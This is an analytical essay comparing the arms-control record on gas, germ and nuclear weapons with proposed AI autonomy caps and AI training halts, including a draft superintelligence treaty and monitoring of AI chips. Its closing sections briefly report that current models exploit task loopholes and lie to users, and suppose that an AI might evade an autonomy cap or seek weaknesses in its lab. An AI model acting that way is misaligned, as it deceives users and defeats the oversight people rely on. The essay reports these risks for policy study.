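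Records without failures are no easier to compare. No party has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention in 51 years, and the formula used for nuclear weapons gives an upper bound of 5.7 per cent on the annual chance of a first withdrawal. That is higher than the 3.6 per cent bound for nuclear use only because the convention is younger.

For chemical weapons, at least, counts of possession and use can be compared. Poor Toulabi lists 18 states that possessed them at some time after 1945. In Allison and Herzog's corrected count, two of these, Iraq and Iran, used them in a war between states. Possession was far more common than use against another country, but many of the 18 never fought a war in which chemical weapons would have helped them, while all of them could have kept a stockpile in peacetime.

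## Why detection, retaliation and stored weapons affect the two rules differently

An army that fires gas shells must expect its victim to notice within hours, while a government with a secret stockpile may benefit from it for years. A repeated game, a model in which players face the same choice repeatedly, gives some idea of how much that difference matters.

### How slow detection rewards cheating

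Suppose two rival states agree to do without a weapon. Each year that both comply, each gains *c* compared with having no agreement, because it spends less and has less to fear. A state that cheats still gets *c*, since its rival is complying, plus an extra *g* a year. After *d* years the rival detects the cheating, and the agreement ends for good. The rival then arms too, and the cheat gets neither *c* nor *g*.

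Governments value benefits this year more than benefits in later years, partly because their leaders may be out of office by then. The discount factor, *δ*, measures this. If *δ* is 0.9, a benefit next year counts 90 per cent as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit in two years counts 81 per cent as much. A benefit of 1 every year for ever, starting now, is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

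Complying for ever is therefore worth *c*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating is worth (*c* + *g*)(1 − *δ*^*d*)/(1 − *δ*), because the cheat collects both amounts but only for *d* years. Compliance pays if it is worth at least as much as cheating, and rearranging that condition gives:

*g*/*c* ≤ *δ*^*d*/(1 − *δ*^*d*)

The right-hand side is the greatest temptation the agreement can survive, as a multiple of the yearly benefit of mutual restraint.

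| Years until detection | Greatest temptation the agreement survives, with *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 0.2 |

If detection takes one year, the cheat gains *g* once and loses *c* each year from the second onwards, a loss worth 9*c*. If it takes 17 years, the gains are worth about 8.3*g*, and the lost benefits are worth only 1.7*c* because they are so distant. Seventeen years is roughly the time between the Biological Weapons Convention's entry into force in 1975 and Russia's admission in 1992 that the Soviet programme had continued. With a delay that long, the ban would deter only a government that valued a secret arsenal at no more than a fifth of what it gained from mutual restraint.

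On these numbers, a use restriction looks far more durable, because a gas attack on a well-organised enemy is detected within days. But governments are tempted to use a weapon mostly in wartime, when the other quantities change too. A weapon that might save a losing army is worth much more than one in storage, so *g* rises. Leaders who expect to fall if they lose also have less reason to care about the future. If *δ* drops to 0.5, the limit with a one-year delay falls from 9 to 1. Possession bans have to hold mostly in peacetime, when governments can be more patient.

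### Where the game goes wrong

The game assumes that the victim of a breach can still punish it, but an attack that wins the war escapes punishment. In his draft chapters for the IILJ seminar, Morrow models a war as a series of battles. Breaking a rule can raise a side's chance of winning the next battle, but it also increases the harm both sides suffer from fighting. If a government would gain from a violation on the first day, it has no reason to wait. Otherwise, the temptation to break the rule grows as a side gets closer to victory, because the difference between winning and losing the next battle becomes larger.

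History only partly fits this. Iraq turned to gas when its position was getting worse, as Morrow himself recounts, and Hitler raised the idea of using it in 1944, when he was losing.

Another assumption is that detection leads to punishment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Suppose that a rival who discovers a breach punishes it with probability *p*, and otherwise lets the cheating continue permanently. The limit becomes *pδ*^*d*/(1 − *pδ*^*d*). With *δ* at 0.9 and a one-year delay, lowering *p* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the limit from 9 to about 0.8. Keeping *p* at 1 but lengthening the delay to between seven and eight years would cut it by the same amount.

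The United States gave up its germ weapons before the treaty existed, and it did not rebuild them when it learned that the Soviet germ weapons programme breached the treaty. The Soviet Union therefore stood to lose little of the benefit *c* by being caught, and quicker detection alone might not have deterred it. Quick detection did not help Iran much either, because the Security Council imposed no sanctions on Iraq for its gas attacks.

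A victim also has to know whom to punish and for what. Morrow calls the difficulty of telling what the other side has done "noise". A victim that ignores a violation by disobedient soldiers may invite more violations, but one that retaliates may start a spiral of retaliation that neither government wanted. UN investigators confirmed that sarin had been used at Ghouta but had no mandate to say who used it.

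Doubt about compliance weakens an agreement even when nobody cheats. If there is a one in ten chance each year that a rival wrongly accuses a compliant state and ends the agreement, complying is worth about 5.3*c* instead of 10*c*, so honest states have much less reason to comply. False accusations are more likely under a possession ban with a purpose test.

### Why governments refuse close inspection

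Inspectors could shorten the delay before detection, but governments often refuse to admit them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also show its rival where to attack.

In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The monitoring state must be likely enough to detect secret work to deter cheating, but it must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both states would gain from one.

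Leaving out the cost of the secret programme, the condition for deterring cheating is:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G*

Here *λ* is the chance that secret work produces the weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the watcher detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the weapon would gain for its owner, and *S* is the most the watcher can offer in return for compliance. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheating becomes known, through either success or detection. The watcher has to monitor a state much more closely if that state can build the weapon quickly. For example, if *G* is four times *S*, *τ* has to be at least a third when *λ* is 10 per cent, and at least three-quarters when *λ* is 20 per cent.

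The model assumes that everyone learns at once when secret arming succeeds. Outsiders did not learn of Biopreparat's success for many years, so the model probably understates how much inspection a germ weapons ban needs.

Coe and Vaynman's most vivid case is Iraq after 1991. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding weapons programmes and for keeping him alive. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. This concern explains Iraq's later obstruction well, but explains less about the years before 1995, when Iraq was also hiding a real germ weapons programme.

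The trade-off also helps to explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship even without inspections, so a limit on battleships didn't require them. Limits on armies and aircraft required inspections because civilian factories could quickly produce bombers. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

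When the superpowers negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but later realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. In the second round of talks, the two sides agreed on narrower access, with a sensor outside a missile factory to detect banned missiles without revealing the design of the others. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can itself make arms control possible, so the new leadership may have mattered as much as the sensor.

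Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it does not show that secrecy was the decisive obstacle in each of them, because a government that simply wants to keep a weapon can also say that inspectors would be spies.

The trade-off is more severe for possession bans than for use restrictions because checking for a hidden stockpile usually means entering the other side's bases and laboratories, whereas a country under gas attack can examine its own casualties on its own territory. There are exceptions in both directions. Satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. When Japan stated in 1942 that it would follow the rules on prisoners of war, the Allies could not verify that it did, because the camps were behind Japanese lines.

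An international inspectorate can ease the problem by reporting only whether a state has complied, if both sides trust it. Nearly every country has accepted the OPCW's inspectors on those terms, so the trade-off is not always severe. It seems to be worse for germ weapons, since the United States rejected the 2001 draft protocol partly to protect defence and business secrets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* predicts that negotiators will concentrate on capabilities they can monitor well enough and on behaviour that states should avoid. If Coe and Vaynman are right, those priorities are sensible.

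### Why "none" is an easier line than "some"

Even a rule that everyone can observe needs a limit that both sides recognise. The American economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). Enemies at war can seldom negotiate, so each has to guess which limit the other will respect, knowing that the other is guessing too. They can only settle on a limit that stands out to both.

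A complete ban on using nuclear weapons avoids the questions that partial limits raise. A limit of ten weapons is no more natural than a limit of eleven or twenty. A rule allowing their use only against troops leaves open how close to a village they may fall. Once a side has used one against an exceptional target, using another against a second target will seem almost as justified.

The limit does not have to be fair or make military sense. Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), gives an example from the Korean War, when the United States did not bomb airfields in China. The unspoken rule was that Chinese air raids had to start from North Korea, so pilots flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

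Such lines can still fail, especially if an official who dislikes the rule breaks it when little is at stake. Schelling cites the historian McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that Dulles and Radford saw Dien Bien Phu partly as a chance to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable. In the 1970s, opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, similarly feared that leaders would be more willing to use it and that its use would make larger nuclear weapons easier to use.

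A complete ban on possession is harder to verify than any other limit, although Schelling's argument seems to favour complete bans on possession as well as use. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because one hidden bomb matters far more when the other side has none. In their condition, *G* is larger. By contrast, everybody notices the first violation of a ban on use.

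The bans on germ and chemical weapons allow dangerous materials in amounts that suit a peaceful purpose, so they are a form of "some" rather than "none". Two governments can agree completely on the principle and still argue for years about whether a particular fermenter serves a peaceful purpose.

### How stigma can outlast the threat of retaliation

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described restraint with gas in the Second World War as reciprocal and enforceable only by the threat of using gas in return. He thought the Geneva Protocol merely offered both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose. Nuclear restraint later extended to enemies that had no nuclear weapons. All the cases of non-use that Schelling examined in his Nobel lecture were of this kind, except the standoff between the superpowers, which he explained by mutual deterrence.

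Schelling's explanation is that a record of restraint becomes valuable in itself. In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that doing so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling thought the nineteen years were part of the reason the decision would be so serious. Breaking the record would destroy something other governments had come to rely on, and the longer the record lasted, the greater the loss would be. By the 1980s, he believed, nobody even considered that the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat in Afghanistan.

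To add stigma to the repeated game, suppose that an open violator loses *s* a year in allies, trade and support at home, whatever the victim does. If the victim cannot retaliate, the threat of losing *c* disappears, but restraint is still rational as long as *s* is at least as large as *g*. A hidden stockpile brings no such loss until someone finds it. With *δ* at 0.9, a penalty that arrives after 17 years counts for a sixth as much as the same penalty today. Stigma should therefore protect a use restriction better than a possession ban, unless it also makes scientists refuse the work or report it. About 60,000 people worked in the Soviet programme, yet Pasechnik did not defect until 14 years after the treaty took effect.

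Schelling did not know whether the nuclear tradition could recover if someone broke it. A second attack might horrify people as much as Hiroshima had, or it might show that the weapons were useful. The stigma against gas survived its use in the First World War, Ethiopia and Iraq, which gives some reason for hope. But the surviving stigma was weak enough that the later offenders all expected, correctly, to get away with using gas for some time.

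He also thought rules about developing weapons could strengthen a rule about use. In his view, the best argument for a treaty banning nuclear tests was that nearly 200 countries would be ratifying a statement of revulsion against nuclear explosions. If he was right, use restrictions and limits on weapons development can support each other.

### Stored weapons as a deterrent and a temptation

A state that stores gas can retaliate in kind against a gas attack, so its stock helps to uphold the rule against use. But the stock also lets the state break that rule without warning. Germany's stock probably helped to deter the Allies from using gas in 1944, but it would also have let Hitler start gas warfare at short notice.

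A possession ban gives others time to respond to a violation. If building a weapon takes *b* years and others detect the work after *d* years, they have *b* − *d* years to respond. A stockpile reduces *b* to almost zero. Destroying it helps only if rebuilding would take longer than *d* years, which depends on what factories, materials and trained people remain.

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that the margin would be dangerously small for nuclear weapons. He took "having the bomb" to mean being able to produce a certain number of weapons by a certain date. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but India, which had already made some, might need only a few weeks to make more. A government could hide enough plutonium for one bomb in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. In a serious crisis, each former nuclear power would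 expect the others to rearm and would hurry to do so first. The winner could use its first few bombs to destroy its rivals' facilities, or threaten to do so unless they surrendered.

He also considered how the race might be avoided. Former nuclear powers could deter each other by making clear that they would match any rearmament, or they could agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection. Brookings (2012) published a similar proposal, under which an abolition treaty would need clear rules for how major powers might rearm after another country's violation. But such rules would give every government a reason to maintain its bomb-making skills, which would shorten *b* for cheats as well.

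Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also applies to partial measures. Some reformers want to store warheads away from their missiles under international supervision, so that nobody can launch them in haste. But inspectors have to know where the warheads are, and an enemy who learned their location could destroy them there or block the roads to the missiles.

Schelling's warning probably understates the dangers of keeping the weapons. The Soviet submarine captain in 1962 could not have considered firing a nuclear torpedo without one on board. A rearmament race that takes weeks also leaves more time to reconsider than a half-hour missile flight. No case settles the question, because South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up, had no nuclear-armed neighbour to fear.

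A ban on possessing gas and germ weapons removes both the threat of attack with them and the ability to deter such an attack by threatening to respond in kind. Parties may still keep masks, vaccines and other weapons. The United States could give up germ weapons partly because it expected to answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons or a strong ally gives up more of its ability to deter an attack when it signs the same treaty.

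### How the theories fit the cases

| Theory | Prediction | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and retaliation | Use restrictions hold when the victim can reply; unverified possession bans fail in secret | Gas in Europe, 1939–45; Japan in China; Iraq; Soviet germ weapons | Germany's gas attack in 1915; most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Inspection trade-off | States accept limits on weapons that outsiders can count, and refuse when checking would expose other secrets | Battleships; aircraft between the wars; the failed germ weapons protocol | Chemical weapons inspections in nearly every country |
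| Clear lines | Complete bans last longer than partial limits | Gas compared with submarines, 1939–45 | The Hague ban on poison; Cold War ceilings on missiles |
| Stigma | Non-use continues even when the victim cannot reply | Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf | Gas in Ethiopia, Iran and Syria |
| Breakout | States that have disarmed rearm in a crisis | Battleships after 1936; mines after 2022 | No known Indian return to chemical weapons, despite crises with Pakistan |

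Retaliation and stigma explain almost opposite sets of cases. Retaliation explains why Japan gassed Chinese troops but hardly ever American ones, and stigma explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam. An analyst who can choose between the two explanations afterwards can account for nearly any outcome. Morrow warns of this in the IILJ chapters, noting that scholars often infer a norm from the same behaviour they then use the norm to explain. A better test would need evidence that the stigma existed before the decision, such as Eisenhower's and Dulles's complaints about the nuclear taboo in 1953.

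Some of the evidence against the clear-lines theory also comes from a different setting. Schelling was writing about enemies who cannot talk to each other. The superpowers could spend years negotiating missile numbers in peacetime, so their success in agreeing to allow some missiles rather than none does little to weaken his argument about war. The failure of the Hague ban on poison is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the rule was so simple.

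The main problem for the repeated game is explaining why states comply without inspections. Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could have hidden a small programme for years, and few seem to have tried. Lamberth and Scharre note that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions also have no formal inspections, although they require states to be open about destroying their stocks. The game fits these cases if *g* was close to zero, meaning that most governments did not want the weapon. But then it predicts very little until someone has worked out how much each government wanted it.

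## Limits on AI autonomy and halts on AI capability compared with the weapons record

Governments and companies worldwide want capable AI, mostly for non-military reasons, so the temptation to break any limit on it is much stronger than it is for germ weapons.

An autonomy cap limits what an AI system may decide or do without human approval, regardless of its abilities. A capability halt forbids anyone to build or hold AI systems above a set level of ability or training computation. A cap would let a company keep a system that can write and install software by itself, as long as an engineer approved each installation, while a halt would forbid the company to train that system.

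The weapons record seems to favour limits on AI autonomy over halts on AI capability. States that had gas or nuclear weapons often refrained from using them, while the Soviet Union secretly broke its promise not to possess germ weapons. Developers would also give up less under autonomy limits, since they would keep their systems and most of the benefits, so more of them should be willing to agree. If misuse of AI were as easy to notice as a gas attack, autonomy limits would need little inspection.

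This argument works only if limits on AI autonomy share the features that helped the rules on gas and nuclear weapons hold, and if halts on AI capability share the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Autonomy caps that governments have discussed

The clearest limit on AI autonomy so far concerns nuclear weapons. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the point in its own published statement about the meeting. Neither statement is a treaty, defines human control or provides any way to check it. The two presidents gave up little by agreeing, because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision.

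The Soviet Union had adopted a similar limit in secret. In *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman describes how Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leadership had been killed, but built one that left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. The United States did not know about the system during the Cold War, so it could not have known whether officers made that decision.

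Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have gone much worse. When the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the blinding laser protocol, met in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules for such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

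*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the second phrase was gone. The parties agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

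In *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Stanciuc (2026) blames Russia for the failure. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, also blames the United States.

The Geneva outcome is evidence that states will not readily accept caps just because caps let them keep their systems. Armies could do without gas in 1939, but a drone that can finish its attack after losing its radio link is useful to any army whose enemy jams its signals. The states most able to build such drones resisted even a promise to negotiate limits on them.

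### Proposals for a halt, and one company's delay

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. Their draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

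The main limit is on training, the process that creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. Scher and colleagues measure the scale of training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
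| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit of 10^24 operations is below what some developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times the limit.

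The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. It presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which avoids the long arguments about intent that the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention can lead to.

Scher and colleagues cite earlier treaties as precedents for nearly every article. They use the Washington Naval Treaty for setting a limit below what states already have, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty for monitoring factories. They add that a precedent shows a measure is possible, not that it will be effective. This caution is necessary because both treaties have ended.

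Some of the draft's precedents fit badly. It cites the blinding laser protocol as an example of preventing a dangerous new technology, but the protocol lets states develop the weapons, so it is a better precedent for a cap. The draft takes its short-notice "challenge inspections" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this.

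A treaty of this kind also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. It recommends a five-year limit on training computation, during which a new organisation would work out when the limit can safely be relaxed. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A known weakness of a fixed end date is that developers could spend the last months preparing for it, and Britain started building two battleships the day after the naval limits expired.

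Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken roughly that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. The notice period gives much less protection against a member that leaves, because it would already have data centres and could start a large training run on the day its notice ended. North Korea, by contrast, took nearly four years to test a bomb after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

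The closest thing to a real halt on AI capability is small, voluntary and temporary. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay is mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

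Anthropic's delay, like Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons in 1969, did not depend on anyone else's promise. But Nixon permanently gave up weapons that his officials thought nearly useless, while Anthropic briefly postponed something it wants very much. The delay shows that a company will make some sacrifice for safety, but it gives little evidence of whether rivals would keep to a long halt.

### What each side thinks can be controlled

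Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity. States in the nineteenth century could restrict exploding bullets, but they could not have agreed to ban industry. A rule of "no AI" would also be less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but that states might prohibit particular uses if they can agree on which ones and check that others comply.

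Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law writing for the Hoover Institution, agrees that AI is too diffuse to ban outright. She argues that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. She cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a success. Under that treaty, inspectors could count stockpiles and watch their destruction, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces.

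Scher and colleagues think that some systems are too dangerous for anyone to have. In their view, nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what people want, so a rule on its use would come too late. They also argue that controlling what existing models do would take more invasive monitoring than controlling the training of new ones.

The two positions overlap more than they seem to. The draft agreement does not ban AI, and because it limits computing operations, it does not need an exact definition of AI. Lamberth and Scharre call limits on large-scale computing "particularly attractive", because even a leaky system of controls would work if violators had to assemble huge numbers of chips. They see training as the most effective point of control. But their main example is the American restriction on selling AI chips to China, which one country imposes on another, whereas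 Scher and colleagues are asking both countries to restrict themselves.

AI developers and their critics disagree in a similar way. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He thinks AI can be built safely and fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Lifland's group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement, because it expects the safety problem to take many years to solve.

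Amodei's essay also proposes a legal limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, according to the outline in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such a limit would fall somewhere between a cap and a halt.

### Whether a cap is a total or a conditional rule

Most caps on AI autonomy are conditional use rules. They let a system work all day but require a person's approval for some of its actions. An equivalent of the wartime rule against gas would let developers build a capable system but never turn it on, which would defeat the purpose of building it. In this respect, autonomy caps resemble the submarine rule, which collapsed in wartime, more than the gas rule.

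An AI system's owner, like a submarine captain, has to wait to comply, and the burden grows with the amount of work the system does. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each request. Checking 1,000 requests a day would take more than eight hours. At 10,000 a day, the owner needs ten reviewers, or can tell one reviewer to spend three seconds on each request. Three-second approvals still satisfy a rule that a person must approve every action, but the reviewer isn't really checking the requests.

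A limit on AI autonomy can be total if it covers a single function. For example, a rule that no machine may decide to launch nuclear weapons applies at all times and has no exceptions to argue about. It is also easy to obey because it has little effect on ordinary uses of AI. Such a rule is probably the best case for the analogy with weapons control.

Even here, control is a matter of degree. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and ranks the possible responses, and a president has ten minutes to choose, the president makes the decision but the system has shaped nearly everything that went into it. Trabucco points out that human control also includes the lawyers who assess a weapon before an army uses it. A government that wanted a loose definition could say that its lawyers' approval months earlier was enough control.

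### Who could see a breach, and who could commit one

If a company or a military command removes the approval step from a system in a data centre, outsiders see no change, because the same model runs on the same chips and uses about the same amount of power. A gas attack, by contrast, leaves visible victims. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of limits on AI in nuclear command, which an adversary probably could not observe. Other governments might learn of a breach only from a whistleblower or after an accident or other failure. Detection could take years, and in the repeated game a long delay removes most of the reason to comply. A cap inside a data centre therefore has the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which is that breaches are hard to detect.

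Limits on machines that operate in public are easier to check. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how unmanned ships should behave near other vessels, whose crews could see whether the ships follow them.

Morrow found that states complied best with rules that only commanders could break, such as the rule against using gas. But many people can break a cap on AI autonomy. An engineer under pressure might widen a system's permissions, or a user tired of requests might approve them all in advance. A soldier who has lost contact with headquarters might let a drone choose its own target. Such breaches would accumulate even if governments meant to comply, and a rival would struggle to tell which ones a government had ordered. Nuclear launch is again the exception, because few people are involved in it.

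Far fewer people can carry out a very large training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. In this respect, a halt on large training runs resembles the rule against gas more closely than an autonomy cap does. The draft's restrictions on research would be much harder to enforce, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed.

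The speed of a breach matters too. A shortage of gas bombs helped keep the United States from gassing Japan in 1945, but an engineer might need only a few seconds to remove an approval step. Lamberth and Scharre warn that if a permitted weapon differs from a forbidden one only in its software, a state can update the software after the inspectors leave.

They consider some ways round this problem. Inspectors could attach devices that report any change to the software, but a routine update on the eve of a war might then look like a violation. Engineers could also build the limits into hardware that nobody can reprogram. Or states could regulate something visible. If they feared swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried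 nuclear warheads. But a ban on all small armed drones is a possession ban, so where outsiders cannot check a limit on use, the practical alternative may be to limit possession.

### Whether inspectors could track chips like nuclear material

Supporters of a halt often compare AI chips with uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with inspectors, seals and over 1,400 cameras. New AI chips should be easy to track because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for producing them.

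Finding chips that have already been sold is harder. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If speed and price rise in proportion to the number of chips, larger hidden clusters compare as follows.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate cost | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Scher and colleagues on finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | 4 months | Below this number, perhaps quite difficult |
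| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | Probably feasible for intelligence services |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 3 hours | Easy |

Someone with about 400 hidden chips, costing some $12 million, could therefore exceed the main limit in a month, and inspectors might well miss the chips. But the limit is deliberately low. A model trained with 10^24 operations using 2025 methods would be weaker than models that already existed that year. Training a model far more capable than existing ones would take many more chips, which would be much easier to find.

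This safety margin lasts only if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After four years, a developer would need 1/81 as many. A model that now takes two years to train on 16 chips would then take about nine days on the same chips, and the draft lets anyone keep 16 chips without telling inspectors. By contrast, the IAEA has for decades treated about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Because better training methods reduce the number of operations needed, the draft restricts research as well as chips, although inspectors would find research the hardest part to monitor.

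Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the draft allows running existing models but bans training large new ones. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting existing models run. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. But most of these techniques are immature, and the draft cites an estimate that reliable monitoring devices inside the chips would take two to five years to develop.

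Until then, inspectors would need constant access to data centres, some of which hold military or commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman identified the same problem in weapons inspections. The draft suggests less intrusive monitoring for the most sensitive sites, but those are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

States that kept their chips under monitoring could break out of the agreement quickly. Scher and colleagues accept that a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild if states instead destroyed their chips and the factories that make them. They keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and rely on other states to intervene in time. The draft would allow cyber attacks and military strikes on data centres as a last resort. This kind of halt is more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets states run reactors under inspection, than like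 the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

### Why inspectors cannot collect every copy of a model

Once inspectors have watched a state destroy its chemical agents, nobody can use those agents again. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can delete in front of inspectors while keeping a copy elsewhere, and inspectors cannot prove that no copies remain.

When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and developers had released the weights of many of them to the public, so those models can no longer be recalled. The draft does not try to withdraw existing models and forbids only extensive further training. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it exempts what existed before a certain date. A capability halt can prevent new models but cannot remove existing ones, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention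 removed the gas India already had.

Models also spread without their owners' consent. Lamberth and Scharre describe how LLaMA, a language model made by Meta, leaked onto an internet forum although the company had tried to limit access. Other developers released open equivalents of the models GPT-3 and DALL·E within about 15 months. Once a model is public, controlling chips helps much less, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

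Copying undermines limits on autonomy at least as much as it undermines halts on capability. A company can require human approval for everything its own system does, but anyone who steals the weights can run the system without that requirement, whereas a halt leaves no new model to steal. One stolen model can also be copied for any number of users, while an enemy that captured a few gas shells would have had only those shells.

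### Stored weapons do not act by themselves

A gas shell in a depot does nothing until someone fires it, so a rule against using gas has to restrain only the people who own it. A capable AI system chooses actions to complete a task and may choose ones its owner has forbidden. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, although their developers have tried to prevent this. Developers also cannot reliably tell from a model's weights why it did something or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation.

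An autonomy cap has to hold against both the developer, who might drop it to save money or win a war, and the AI system, which might find a way around it. The weapons record is evidence only about the first problem, because weapons such as gas cannot act on their own. Decades of restraint with gas show that governments can sometimes keep a weapon without using it.

Germ weapons are the closest parallel to AI because they can kill people without anyone deciding to use them, as happened in the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. But the ban on possessing them is a weaker precedent for halts on AI capability than it seems. The United States supported the ban mainly because the weapons seemed to be of little use, and accidents played a small part in the decision. AI, unlike anthrax, might also look for weaknesses in the laboratory that holds it.

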